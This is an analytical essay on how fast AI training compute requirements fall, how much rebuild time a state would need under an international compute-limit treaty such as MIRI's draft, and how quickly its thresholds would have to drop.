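Prices are easier to observe than training compute, because companies publish them. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) tracked the lowest price for a given score on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games. The price fell about 13-fold a year. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 could score 75 percent on a graduate-level science test for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna did as well for 0.04 cents a question.

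These figures are for running a model, not training it. Developers can reduce the compute needed to run a model by using more in training, either by training a small model for much longer than would otherwise make sense or by distilling a large model into a small one. One analysis cited in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* found that using ten to a hundred times more compute in training can cut the compute for running a model tenfold. A state that is short of chips for training can't make that exchange, so the 13-fold figure would be a misleading estimate of how fast the training compute it needs falls.

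Prices also fall when chips get cheaper or companies accept lower profits. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, tried to remove both effects. They first multiplied the price of each token by the number of tokens a model needed to complete a benchmark, because reasoning models generate so many. From April 2024 to November 2025, the cost of a given score fell 5-fold to 10-fold a year. They then looked only at open-weight models, which sell for little more than the cost of the chips because any company can host them. After they divided out the fall in hardware prices, the remaining decline was about threefold a year.

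That result agrees with the older estimate for pre-training, but it depends on which models are included. Gundlach and colleagues kept only models that were the cheapest for their score or the best for their price. When they included every open-weight model, they found no improvement on the science test after adjusting for hardware. They think this is because many developers had other goals, such as speed.

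The fall was also very uneven. The cost of reaching the highest band of scores on the science test dropped 31-fold a year, compared with 1.7-fold for the lowest. While the cost of a given capability fell, the cost of running the best model of the day rose between 3-fold and 18-fold a year.

Roodman and Bye found that prices fall fastest just after a model first reaches a score, at 66 percent a quarter, or 75-fold a year. Two years later they fall 32 percent a quarter, or 4.7-fold a year. If the rate slowed steadily between those two points, prices would fall about 350-fold over the two years, compared with more than 5,000-fold at the initial rate. Roodman and Bye suggest that the early fall is faster because companies can charge a premium for a new capability until competitors catch up. Training compute may not show the same slowdown, but the pattern is a reason for caution about compounding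 a rate from a model's first few months over five years.

### Why the estimates disagree

Much of the disagreement comes from poor data. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google rarely disclose how much compute they use, so researchers have to guess or leave out many of the most important models. Errors matter a great deal when the method keeps only the model that used the least compute at each capability level, because a model whose compute is underestimated looks like a breakthrough in efficiency. An early version of Scher's analysis put the fall in compute at about 200-fold a year because a couple of database entries were wrong.

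Test scores can exaggerate progress too. Scher's index gave a lot of weight to agentic tasks, which almost nobody had trained models to do two years earlier. Part of the apparent gain in efficiency therefore came from developers starting to train models for new tasks. A state trying to recover its old model's abilities would not benefit from higher scores on tests of other abilities.

Distillation raises the measured rate because researchers usually count only the student's training compute. DistilBERT, an early example from 2019, kept 97 percent of its teacher's performance with 3 percent of the teacher's training compute. Counted this way, the gain is more than thirtyfold, but a state without a teacher model can't get it.

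Reasoning models complicate the comparison in another way, because they do more computation when they answer. Epoch AI has estimated that early reasoning models did as well on some science and mathematics tests as ordinary models with about ten times the training compute. Much of this gain came from a single change in method. If the state's old model already reasoned before it answered, the state can't get the same gain again.

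These effects suggest that 16-fold to 60-fold is too high for a state that has to rebuild without stronger models. The lowest estimates are probably too low, because they leave out post-training, and the speedrun also leaves out better data. For a period of normal research, threefold to tenfold a year seems most reasonable, though the evidence doesn't exclude twofold or 20-fold.

### Three years at different rates

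If the compute needed for a capability falls by a constant factor r each year, then after t years it is

F(t) = F(0) / rᵗ

The table applies this to a capability that originally took 10²⁶ operations. The last column gives the length of the training run on 1,000 H100s at 40 percent of their top speed.

| Yearly factor | Compute needed after three years | Time on 1,000 H100s |
|---|---|---|
| No improvement | 10²⁶ | 4 years |
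| 1.6 | 2.4 × 10²⁵ | 1 year |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10²⁴ | 54 days |
| 10 | 10²³ | 35 hours |

If the compute needed fell at a 1.6-fold rate, a state with 1,000 hidden chips would still need a year of uninterrupted training. At a threefold rate it would need less than two months, so a tenfold rate could save it only that time. By then, preparing data, post-training and fixing mistakes would take longer than the training run.

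The last row is also the hardest to believe, because it requires the state to use about a third of GPT-3's training compute to match a model trained with 10²⁶ operations.

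## Whether efficiency keeps improving while limits are in force

The compute needed for a given capability has fallen by a factor of three to ten each year, but under conditions that an agreement would end. Chip supplies were growing quickly, companies were racing one another, and trailing developers could learn from stronger models that were still running. If most of the yearly fall depended on these conditions, a state that waits five years under limits would gain much less from better methods than past rates suggest.

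### Gains that appear only at large scale

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to trace the efficiency gains of 2012 to 2023 to particular inventions. Anson Ho's statistical study had put those gains at about 22,000-fold. The team replaced the modern components of a small Transformer with older equivalents, one at a time, and measured how much more compute the model needed to reach the same error. Most components made less than a twofold difference.

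Together, the tested changes reduced the compute needed by a factor of only 7.9, even including the switch from the older LSTM design to the Transformer. Multiplying their separate savings would have given a factor of 21.7, so the savings overlap. Adding published estimates for better data and other untested changes still left the total below a factor of 100.

To look for the missing gains, the team trained LSTMs and Transformers of several sizes, with at most 29 million weights. The Transformers improved faster as they grew. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the Transformer to reach a fairly high error, and 29 times as much to reach a lower one. By contrast, refinements to the Transformer since 2017 reduced the compute needed by about the same proportion at every size.

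Gundlach and colleagues then extended these trends to 1.3 × 10²² operations, their figure for a notable 2023 model. At that scale, the switch to the Transformer improved efficiency 352-fold. Changes in how developers divide compute between a bigger model and more text improved it another 3.7-fold, and everything else combined improved it 2.6-fold. The total gain is about 3,360-fold, or 2.1-fold a year, and the first two changes account for 88 percent of it on a logarithmic scale. For a run of 10¹⁶ operations, the total gain might be only 20-fold.

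On this account, developers got most of their gains by applying two inventions to ever larger runs. Gundlach and colleagues illustrate this with a series of modern models, each trained with more compute than the last. The models seem to gain 63 percent a year in efficiency when compared with LSTMs, but their advantage over ordinary Transformers is a constant factor of two. They conclude that limits on compute could slow algorithmic progress substantially. Such limits would also make it harder to discover inventions that look unimpressive in small runs.

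The extrapolation is very long. According to Epoch AI, the LSTM runs used less than 10¹⁷ operations, so the trend has to hold while compute grows more than 100,000-fold. An earlier version of the paper extended the trend to 10²³ operations and got a total above 20,000-fold. The dependence on scale may also change at larger scales. The study stops in 2023, leaves out post-training and includes no experiments on data.

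Even if the extrapolation is right, it explains progress at the frontier better than it explains catch-up. Larger runs can't explain the 8.6-fold yearly fall on Scher's longest trend line, because each model on it used less compute than the one before. Better data, newer methods and distillation are more likely causes.

The experiment also suggests that researchers under a ban could find some of the inventions that help most at large scale. Models with fewer than 30 million weights were enough to show that the Transformer's advantage grows with size, and researchers could look for the same pattern in new designs. They would have trouble confirming that the pattern continues in large models. Epoch AI cites Alex Paino, who helped pre-train OpenAI's GPT-4.5, on the many ideas that work in small runs and then disappoint in large ones.

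Whether efficiency keeps improving depends a lot on where the agreement sets its compute threshold. Training GPT-2 to reason, for example, would probably have been a waste of time. Researchers could still discover a method like that under a threshold a little above 10²⁴ operations, but they might miss it under a threshold of 10²².

### Research that needs compute

Researchers also need chips to test their ideas. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, work out what happens if those chips are the main constraint on research. They measure capability by the time horizon, a figure published by the evaluation group METR. It is the length of task, in the time a skilled person would need, that a model completes half the time. Their model has two equations:

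Y = F(A × C)

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

Y is the time horizon, C is training compute, A is the efficiency of the methods, and E is the compute that researchers use for experiments. λ sets how much extra experiments help, and β sets how quickly new ideas get harder to find.

If E grows at a steady rate for long enough, A grows at λ/β times that rate. Time horizons and OpenAI's research compute both grew steadily until 2025, and from this Whitfill and colleagues derive that growth in the time horizon is proportional to growth in compute, so if compute grows half as fast, the time horizon does too. They applied this to OpenAI's own forecasts, in which spending growth slows after about 2028. They project that the first AI to do month-long tasks with a 50 percent success rate would arrive in 2033 instead of 2029. For an 80 percent success rate, the delay is seven years.

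The result depends on strong assumptions, which Whitfill and colleagues state. In their model, experiment compute is the only input to research, so neither extra staff nor AI assistants can speed up research. This assumption rules out a "software-only singularity", in which AI systems improve themselves faster and faster on the same hardware. The result also assumes that training and experiments keep the same shares of total compute, and that the link between compute and time horizon stays as it was before 2025.

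Whitfill and colleagues tested part of this on the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families, whose members differ in compute but very little in method. A single slope fitted all 30 data points well, though the gains levelled off somewhat for the largest models. They don't consider the result decisive, and other theories would predict the same pattern.

They also ignore the transition from one growth rate to another, because it takes only months while compute is growing fast. If compute stopped growing, the transition would last for years. Their second equation can be solved for that case. With E constant and A starting at 1,

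A(t) = (1 + βgt)^(1/β)

where t is the number of years and g is the natural logarithm of the yearly gain before the limits (1.1 for threefold, 2.3 for tenfold). The table gives the results for two values of β. When β is 1, constant research effort adds the same absolute amount of efficiency each year.

| Yearly gain before limits | β | Total after three years | Total after five years | Five years with no slowdown |
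|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 1 | 4.3-fold | 6.5-fold | 243-fold |
| 3-fold | 0.5 | 7-fold | 14-fold | 243-fold |
| 10-fold | 1 | 7.9-fold | 13-fold | 100,000-fold |
| 10-fold | 0.5 | 20-fold | 46-fold | 100,000-fold |

These five-year totals average 1.5-fold to 2.1-fold a year, and most of the improvement comes early. In the first row, efficiency rises 2.1-fold in the first year and only 1.2-fold in the fifth.

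A ban on large training runs might leave experiment compute roughly constant, as the calculation assumes. Final training runs accounted for less than a tenth of OpenAI's spending on research compute in 2024, so many of the other chips could keep running permitted experiments. But some of the remaining spending went to large models that OpenAI never released, and a ban would cover those training runs too. If the parties also scrapped chips, experiment compute would fall and progress would be slower than the table shows.

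### Learning from stronger models

Some of the measured catch-up comes from followers copying leaders. Epoch AI notes that distillation lets a developer reach an existing capability with fewer resources, but not go beyond the best model trained so far. After the parties switch off their strongest models, they can still distill from stored answers and open-weight models, but they won't have a better model to distill from the following year.

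Distillation would therefore give only a one-time saving, whereas developers can normally repeat it with each new generation of models. If new teacher models had contributed a factor of 1.5 to a threefold yearly fall, a twofold fall would remain without them. This split is illustrative, since nobody has measured the real one. Developers would also lose the hints they get from rivals' releases, as they did from o1.

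### Research on few chips

Much of the work that makes training more efficient needs very little compute, such as the Olmo 3 team's tests of text mixes and the NanoGPT speedrun. The speedrun is about as close as anyone has come to observing progress at fixed compute, though contestants borrow ideas from laboratories with many more chips.

Epoch AI observed in February 2026 that frontier capabilities had improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute, which is easier to explain by better data than by gains from scale. Better reinforcement-learning environments might also compensate for a shortage of compute. Epoch AI's Anson Ho suspects that large gains of this kind are hard to find, because otherwise researchers would already have found them.

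An agreement could even push more people into efficiency research. If nobody could train above a fixed size, companies could sell better models only by improving their methods and data, and engineers who used to manage large runs would need other work. Universities and companies in countries that never signed could also do the research. If they published their results, both parties could use them in a rebuild without having broken any rule.

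### AI systems as researchers

AI systems can now do part of the research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) provides the most detailed evidence of the effect. METR staff spent over eleven weeks at the company, interviewed employees and examined internal data. They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

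Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that Anthropic's scores on the central measure, a version of Epoch AI's capability index, had risen at 1.9 times the earlier rate (95 percent interval 1.5 to 2.8). The figure was 1.4 when models from all developers were included. METR guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80 percent of the current speed-up. Outsiders can't check this properly because Anthropic removed more than half of the evidence METR had found most informative.

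A doubling of overall progress implies a much larger increase in the work that researchers get done. As Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, capability depends on both training compute and methods, so if compute grows no faster than before, methods have to improve two to three times as fast. Methods depend on both experiments and labour, and if these matter equally, labour has to rise by the square of that increase, or fourfold to ninefold. Cotra raises the estimate to about tenfold because ideas get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. Anthropic's staff estimate their own speed-up at about twelvefold.

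Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, disputes how much of that acceleration is due to AI. A company whose researchers become more productive has good reason to buy them more chips, and once Tadepalli counts the extra chips, AI's share falls below half. His formula makes progress proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45. Cutting experiment compute to a tenth would therefore reduce the speed of research to about 35 percent. With ten times the labour as well, research would be about a quarter faster than before the cut. I would not trust the formula that far from the data, though.

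Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, thinks the doubling rules out the strong view that extra research labour achieves almost nothing without faster growth in compute. But Davidson leaves open that a shortage of compute could start to matter later, and that many new methods may emerge only in larger training runs. If they do, a cap on the size of training runs would slow progress however much labour was available.

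The gains are also uneven across types of work. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, find that the abilities relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR's original chart showed time horizons doubling every four months, and some abilities are still growing exponentially. Models did worse on tasks that need judgement. When METR asked them to design new tests of AI systems, its staff considered none of the designs useful. Much of the work of cutting compute is easy to check, because researchers can see whether a training run reaches the target error sooner, but choosing which new direction to explore is harder to grade.

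Epoch AI's *AI software progress* gives a more modest sign of automation. Contributors to OpenAI's programming tool Codex completed very demanding pieces of code on about 2 percent of working days in spring 2025 and about 8 percent a year later. The same page summarises a July 2026 report by Phil Trammell on why huge numbers of AI researchers might achieve less than expected. Somebody has to divide a problem into parts, coordinate the work and combine the results, and some steps can't begin until others have finished. There could therefore be too little useful work for millions of virtual researchers to do at once.

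Trammell's argument also applies to a state under limits. By the earlier estimate, 1,000 chips could run about 4,000 agents on long tasks, so even a tenth of those chips could run about 400. The state would probably run short of chips for experiments, or of ways to divide the work, before it ran short of agents.

The agents would also stop improving. Anthropic's researchers had the company's newest internal models, which would be switched off under deep restraint. A state under limits would have only the permitted models and any open-weight models already in circulation. Cotra points out that AI's contribution has to keep growing to sustain a faster rate of progress. The boost from a fixed model would fade as ideas got harder to find.

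The equation for constant research effort gives a rough estimate of this effect. If AI assistants doubled the speed of research once, at the start, the five-year total would rise from 6.5-fold to 12-fold in the first row of the table and from 46-fold to about 157-fold in the last. The higher totals average 1.6-fold and 2.7-fold a year, still below the rates before the limits.

### Anthropic's six-week pause

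Anthropic is trying a small version of a ban that covers only large training runs. On 30 November 2026 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company was delaying pre-training of its next model by at least six weeks while smaller-scale research continued. The AI Futures Project modelled the effect, and Lifland (2026) reports in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* a median delay to dangerous capabilities of only two to three days, or about one day for every two to three weeks of pause. He thinks the model slightly underestimates the delay.

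Anthropic will also wait 14 days before it uses each new frontier model for capabilities research. Lifland estimates that the same rule, applied throughout the period of rapid progress, would delay full automation of AI research by about two weeks and automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four. These figures are not directly comparable with those for the delay to pre-training, which happens only once, because the waiting period repeats with every model. They still suggest that, in the model behind these estimates, the speed of progress depends heavily on access to the newest AI researchers.

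A six-week pause is poor evidence about a five-year one. Anthropic still expects to do its large training run and will start it after six more weeks of research, so it recovers part of the lost time. It also kept its chips and its best models, and its rivals kept releasing new models. Under a long ban, nobody would do large training runs, so ideas that need them would remain untested.

The loss of compute growth also compounds. Gundlach and colleagues cite growth of about fourfold a year in the training compute of notable models. At that rate, compute grows about 17 percent in six weeks and about a thousandfold in five years. The two-to-three-day figure is also a forecast for a company close to automating its own research. For both reasons, it would be a mistake to scale that figure up and conclude that a five-year ban would delay progress by only three or four months.

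### Likely rates under two kinds of ban

If only large training runs are banned, efficiency gains of 1.5-fold to 3-fold a year, averaged over five years, seem plausible. The low end fits the speedrun and the calculation with constant experiment compute. The high end requires a fast starting rate and substantial help from permitted AI systems. Progress would probably be faster than average in the first year or two, while researchers worked through ideas they already had. A rate above threefold is possible if data work needs few large experiments, or if small AI systems become good at research.

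A draft agreement by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute would restrict dangerous AI research as well as the scale of training. How much this would slow progress depends on enforcement. The same equation gives average efficiency gains of 1.1-fold to 1.2-fold a year if a ban cut the speed of research by 90 percent, and 1.3-fold to 1.7-fold if it cut the speed by only half.

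| Agreement | Plausible yearly fall in compute needed | Total fall over five years |
|---|---|---|
| No limits | 3-fold to 10-fold | 243-fold to 100,000-fold |
| Ban on large training alone | 1.5-fold to 3-fold | 8-fold to 243-fold |
| Ban that also covers research | 1.1-fold to 1.5-fold | 1.6-fold to 8-fold |

The ranges for the two bans are judgements, because no country has tried either one. Even the low end of the range for a research ban includes some improvement, partly because engineers would still look for cheaper ways to train and run permitted models, and some of what they learned would work on larger models.

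## A worked calculation of how rebuild time changes

Under limits, the compute needed for an old capability might fall by anything from 1.1-fold to 3-fold a year. What this does to rebuild time depends on how many chips the state has and how long it takes to get ready to train. A simple formula combines them:

T(t) = P(t) + C / (A(t) × S)

- t is the number of years between the start of the limits and the decision to rebuild.
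- T(t) is the rebuild time.
- P(t) is the preparation time, in which the state gathers people, repairs code, assembles data and gets its hardware working. Much of this can happen in parallel, so P is closer to the length of the slowest task than to the sum of them all.
- C is the training compute that the capability first needed.
- A(t) is the cumulative efficiency gain since the limits began. It starts at 1.
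- S is the combined speed of the available chips, in useful operations per second.

The second term, C / (A × S), is the training time. All the figures below are illustrative. C is 10²⁷ operations, about twice the largest known run. The state has 10,000 chips that each do 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, about 40 percent of an H100's top speed in 16-bit arithmetic. Training that starts on day one would take 2.5 × 10⁸ seconds, or 7.9 years.

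Lower-precision arithmetic could halve that time. But 40 percent is a good rate for a team out of practice. In their cost estimates, Denain and Wu assume 15 to 35 percent for pre-training on a similar chip. At 25 percent, the run would take nearly 13 years.

### Why preparation sets the floor

The table shows the position after three years, with six months of preparation.

| Yearly efficiency gain | Total gain | Training time | Rebuild time |
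|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 7.9 years | 8.4 years |
| 1.5-fold | 3.4-fold | 2.3 years | 2.8 years |
| 3-fold | 27-fold | 107 days | 9.5 months |
| 10-fold | 1,000-fold | 3 days | 6.1 months |

Going from 1.5-fold to 3-fold progress saves the state about two years, but going from 3-fold to 10-fold saves less than four months. Once training takes three days, even algorithms that cut this to zero would save only three more days, so the rebuild time then depends mainly on know-how and data. Better records or a more experienced team might still save months.

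Preparation becomes the larger part of rebuild time once efficiency has improved 16-fold, which takes two and a half years at 3-fold a year and nearly seven at 1.5-fold a year. Well beyond that point, rebuild time depends little on which estimate of algorithmic progress is right. Five years at 10-fold a year would give an absurdly short training time of 42 minutes, but the rebuild time would still be six months.

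GPT-2 is a small real example of how rebuild time changes. In 2019 OpenAI trained it in 168 hours on 32 of Google's chips. Willison (2026) quotes Andrej Karpathy, the creator of nanochat, as saying he could beat GPT-2's score in 3.04 hours on eight H100s. Further progress can cut training time by at most about three more hours, so anyone repeating this would spend most of their time preparing the code and data.

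Meta's overhaul of its pre-training gives a rough idea of how long preparation takes at a large company. According to *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026), Meta spent nine months rebuilding its pre-training software and methods. It calculated from a series of small models that it could then match its previous model, Llama 4 Maverick, with less than a tenth of the compute. On the illustrative chips, a tenfold gain would cut training from 7.9 years to 9.5 months, making nine months of preparation well worthwhile. Meta was trying to improve on its old methods, which is harder than restoring them, but it also had plenty of staff, data and chips. Six months may be optimistic for a state that has trained nothing large for years, especially if it has lost its tasks and graders.

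### Four cases

The next table applies the formula to four situations. It assumes two weeks to restore stored weights and six months of initial preparation in the other cases.

| Case | Yearly efficiency gain | At the start | After 3 years | After 5 years | After 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights kept | Irrelevant | 2 weeks | 2 weeks | 2 weeks | 2 weeks |
| Weights destroyed, research continuing | 2-fold | 8.4 years | 1.5 years | 9 months | 6 months |
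| Weights destroyed, research nearly stopped | 1.1-fold | 8.4 years | 6.5 years | 5.4 years | 3.6 years |
| Nuclear-like | None | 8.4 years | 9.2 years | 9.7 years | 10.9 years |

In the nuclear-like case, methods do not improve and preparation takes three months longer for every year of disuse. The 2-fold rate is roughly the middle of the range for a ban that covers only large training runs. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) gives some reason to expect research to continue under such a ban. It counts how many known innovations researchers could have developed within various compute caps, and concludes that caps alone would probably not slow algorithmic progress dramatically.

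Finke recommends that a country give four months' notice before withdrawing from an agreement. A state that had kept its weights could be running its old model long before the notice expired.

A model counts as destroyed only if its training checkpoints are destroyed too. *The Closing Window* points out that developers save many checkpoints during training. A checkpoint saved nine-tenths of the way through would leave only a tenth of the run to complete, which would take 9.5 months instead of 7.9 years, even with no progress in methods.

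The starting figure of 8.4 years is too high for the case where research continues, because the state would not begin training at once. If methods improve by a factor of r each year, it should wait until the training time has fallen to 1/ln(r) years. Epoch AI's limit of about nine months for a sensible training run is based on the same rule. With 2-fold annual progress, the state would wait two and a half years, train for 1.4 years and finish in 3.9 years. It could do most of its preparation during the wait. With 1.1-fold progress, waiting gains nothing, so the state would face an eight-year run. Eight years is probably somewhat high too, because the state's methods might improve faster once it dropped the limits.

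### When lost know-how outweighs better methods

Over the next year, training time falls by a fraction 1 − 1/r of its current length. Rebuild time rises if preparation time grows by more days than training time falls. If r is 3, for example, a training time of 107 days would fall by 71 days, so rebuild time would rise only if preparation grew by more than 71 days.

Suppose research continues at a 2-fold rate but preparation also lengthens by three months a year, as in the nuclear-like case. Rebuild time falls from 8.4 years to a low of about two years after four and a half years, then climbs to three years by the end of the decade. The later rise depends on skill continuing to decay for ten years, but the evidence from AI projects suggested that lost skill would add between a month and a year in total. If preparation stopped growing once it had lengthened by a year, rebuild time would keep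 falling towards 18 months.

Better algorithms also can't save more time than the original training run would have taken. A state whose run would take 7.9 years on day one could save much more than the year that lost skills might add. A state with 100,000 chips could do the same run in 289 days. If lost skills added a year, its rebuild would take longer than on day one, however good the algorithms became. With these figures, the dividing line is about 80,000 chips. Deep restraint could therefore make rebuilding slower for a state that kept large data centres and faster for one with a small hidden stock, even if both lost the same skills and had the same methods.

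### More chips and better chips

The next table varies the number of chips. It assumes 2-fold yearly progress and six months of preparation, with no loss of skill and no waiting.

| Chips | Rebuild time at the start | After 3 years | After 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 80 years | 10.4 years | 3 years |
| 10,000 | 8.4 years | 1.5 years | 9 months |
| 100,000 | 1.3 years | 7.2 months | 6.3 months |
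| 1.5 million | 6.6 months | 6.1 months | 6 months |

The last row is the capacity of the largest known data centre. A state that kept that much capacity would gain almost nothing from better methods, because training already takes less than three weeks without them. Algorithmic progress matters most to a state with few chips, which an agreement would otherwise hold back most effectively.

Small stocks of chips are hard to rule out. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* puts the cumulative world total at more than 15 million H100-equivalents, so 10,000 is less than 0.1% of it. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft agreement, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), covers any cluster larger than 16 H100-equivalents. A cluster of 16 would need about 5,000 years for the illustrative run, and would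 still need nearly five years after a decade of 2-fold annual progress.

Negotiators could also use the formula in reverse, starting with the rebuild time they want. The LessWrong post *AI Breakout Time* proposes something similar for the time needed to go from permitted AI to gravely dangerous AI. It suggests a target of two to three years, so that the true figure is at least one year even if the estimate is badly wrong. With the figures used here, a two-year rebuild time allows 53,000 chips at the start. With 2-fold progress, the allowance has to halve every year, to 6,600 after three years and 1,650 after five.

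In Gan's model, quadrupling the compute for research only doubles its pace, whereas in the formula, quadrupling the chips makes training four times as fast. The difference is reasonable because research takes new ideas as well as compute, while repeating a known training recipe mostly takes compute. But a state that still has research to do before it can train would face the same diminishing returns during preparation.

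Better chips shorten training just as better methods do. If performance per dollar kept growing at Epoch AI's central estimate of 49 percent a year (the 90 percent interval is 36 to 66 percent) and the state could buy the new chips, a 2-fold yearly gain from methods would become a 3-fold gain overall for the same spending. The effect is larger where research has nearly stopped. In that case, a rebuild after five years would take 1.2 years on the new chips, compared with 5.4 on the old ones. If a research ban did not cover chip development, better chips would remove most of the delay it caused.

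Chips improve unevenly, however. Performance per dollar rose only 6 percent a year from 2023 to mid-2024, then roughly doubled each year as buyers moved to a new generation. By the end of 2025, Nvidia's GB300 offered 2.3 times as much performance per dollar as the H100. These figures are based on peak speeds, and the engineers might use part of the saving to get their software working well on unfamiliar chips.

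### What the formula leaves out

The formula's most important omission is the chance that the first full training run fails. If a run breaks down halfway and has to start again, the state loses half the training time, which is more than a year for a 2.3-year run but only a day and a half for a three-day run. A state that can train in three days can fail ten times without much delay. Further efficiency gains are therefore worth somewhat more than the formula suggests, especially to an inexperienced team.

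The state may also have to repeat experiments. Redoing all of them on the same 10,000 chips could turn a one-year training run into four to ten years of computing, based on the spending shares that Denain and Wu found. With good records, the state would avoid most of this work, but records tend to be incomplete.

METR (2026) found this problem in the NanoGPT speedrun, where 36 contributors cut training time from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes in 22 months. The published records show only the ideas that worked, so nobody can tell how many attempts failed. Even in the working code, one setting had no effect for months before an AI agent noticed the fault.

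Old results may also stop holding when methods change. For example, a data mix or learning rate that suited the old model may not suit a new design. The state could follow its old recipe exactly, but then it would get none of the efficiency gain in A. To use five years of better methods, it has to find out which old results still hold, and this lengthens P. The formula treats A and P as independent, so it includes the benefit of new methods but not the extra time needed to test them.

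Extra chips only partly shorten this testing, because some steps depend on the results of earlier ones. Fortune (2026) reports that Meta calls Muse Spark the first step on a "scaling ladder", where each generation of models validates the last before the company trains a bigger one. If a rebuilding state trained four test models in turn and needed three weeks to train and study each, the tests alone would take nearly three months.

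## Research limits and falling compute thresholds

As methods improve, a fixed limit on training compute allows increasingly capable models. Negotiators can respond by banning the research behind these improvements or by lowering the limit. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Berkeley nonprofit, proposes both in its draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. MIRI expects superintelligence, meaning AI far smarter than people at every mental task, to cause human extinction if anybody builds it with present methods. It wants the agreement to last until that danger has passed, which could take decades, long enough for even slow progress in methods to accumulate.

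### What the draft would limit

The United States and China would lead the agreement through a council in which each has a veto. A technical body under the council would set detailed rules and coordinate inspections. MIRI's *Summary*, from May 2026, keeps the limits of the November 2025 text:

| Activity | Limit | Above the limit |
|---|---|---|
| New training run | 10²⁴ operations | Banned |
| Further training of a model from before the agreement | 10²³ operations | Banned |
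| Any training run | 10²² operations | Needs approval from American and Chinese inspectors on site |
| Chips in one place or network | 16 H100s or equivalent | Must be in a declared, monitored facility |

The limit on chips supports the limits on training. Sixteen H100s, running 8-bit arithmetic at half their top speed, take about a week to do 10²² operations and two years to do 10²⁴. Someone with a small unmonitored cluster could train small models freely, but a banned run would take too long to be practical.

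By mid-2025, between 50 and 100 models had taken more than 10²⁴ operations to train. Scher and colleagues would let people keep running them, partly because many of them are publicly available to download. The 10²³ limit is meant to stop people from making these models much stronger, but it may be too high. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), fine-tuning, or further training for a particular purpose, typically takes less than 1 percent of the compute used in pre-training. For a model trained with 10²⁵ operations, that is less than 10²³. DeepSeek also needed only about 10²³ operations for R1-Zero's reinforcement learning.

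Scher and colleagues assumed that 2025 models could do little to advance AI research. They accept that once a model can automate much of that research, an agreement has to control how people use models as well as how they train them. METR's assessment of Anthropic suggests that the best models of late 2026 are at least close to that point. A treaty signed now would therefore probably need more intrusive inspections than the draft provides for.

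### How fast the threshold has to fall

To keep the same capability out of reach, the compute threshold has to fall as fast as algorithmic efficiency rises. If efficiency rises r-fold each year, the threshold has to drop from 10²⁴ to 10²² FLOP in ln(100) / ln(r) years. The limit of 16 chips has to shrink at the same rate, because a hidden cluster of a given size can do more each year.

| Yearly efficiency gain | 10²⁴ falls to 10²³ | 10²⁴ falls to 10²² | 16 chips fall to one |
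|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1-fold | 24 years | 48 years | 29 years |
| 1.5-fold | 5.7 years | 11 years | 6.8 years |
| 3-fold | 2.1 years | 4.2 years | 2.5 years |
| 10-fold | 1 year | 2 years | 1.2 years |

If the agreement banned only large training runs, efficiency would plausibly rise 1.5-fold to 3-fold a year, and the threshold would reach 10²² in 4 to 11 years. A research ban that held progress to 1.1-fold to 1.5-fold a year would extend this to between 11 and 48 years. The calculation assumes that small runs gain as much from new methods as large ones, which is not true of every method.

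A threshold of 10²² operations would ban even SmolLM3, a small model with 3 billion weights. The threshold for inspection would have to fall too. If it stayed 100 times lower than the threshold for the ban, it would be 10²⁰ operations, which a single H100 can do in a little over a day. A graduate student would then need American and Chinese inspectors to approve an experiment that fits on one rented chip. The technical body could exempt fields it considers safe, such as medicine or self-driving cars, but either government could veto an exemption.

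Inspectors would also have far more to do. In *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, Pistillo, Van Arsdale and colleagues count two models above 10²³ operations in 2017 and more than 200 by the time they wrote. They warn that a low threshold burdens regulators as well as developers.

The number of sites would grow even faster. Suppose 1 percent of the world's 15 million H100-equivalents sat in groups of 16, just small enough to escape monitoring. After one year of threefold progress, the limit would fall to five chips, and inspectors would have to find and monitor more than 9,000 new sites. Scher and colleagues think data centres with 10,000 chips are probably fairly easy to find, but expect groups of fewer than 100 to be quite difficult to find. They are unsure about data centres with 1,000.

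MIRI compares 16 H100s to the cluster of a well-funded university laboratory, and estimates that one H100 has three to ten times the capacity of most consumer PC hardware. If algorithms became three times as efficient each year, the limit would fall to the level of ordinary home computers after three and a half to four and a half years. Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could monitor home computers, and would not want a government to try. This is their main argument for restricting research as well.

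### Who would lower it

Under the draft, the technical body can test models trained with permitted amounts of compute and propose a lower threshold if the models are more capable than expected. In an emergency, its director can change the thresholds immediately, but the change lapses after 30 days unless the council approves it.

The United States and China each have a veto, so either could restore the old, looser limit by refusing to agree. They might well disagree, because a lower threshold would hurt whichever country did more medium-sized training. They could also dispute the evidence, and a government that wanted to keep the threshold high could tell its laboratories to leave their best methods out of the runs that inspectors test.

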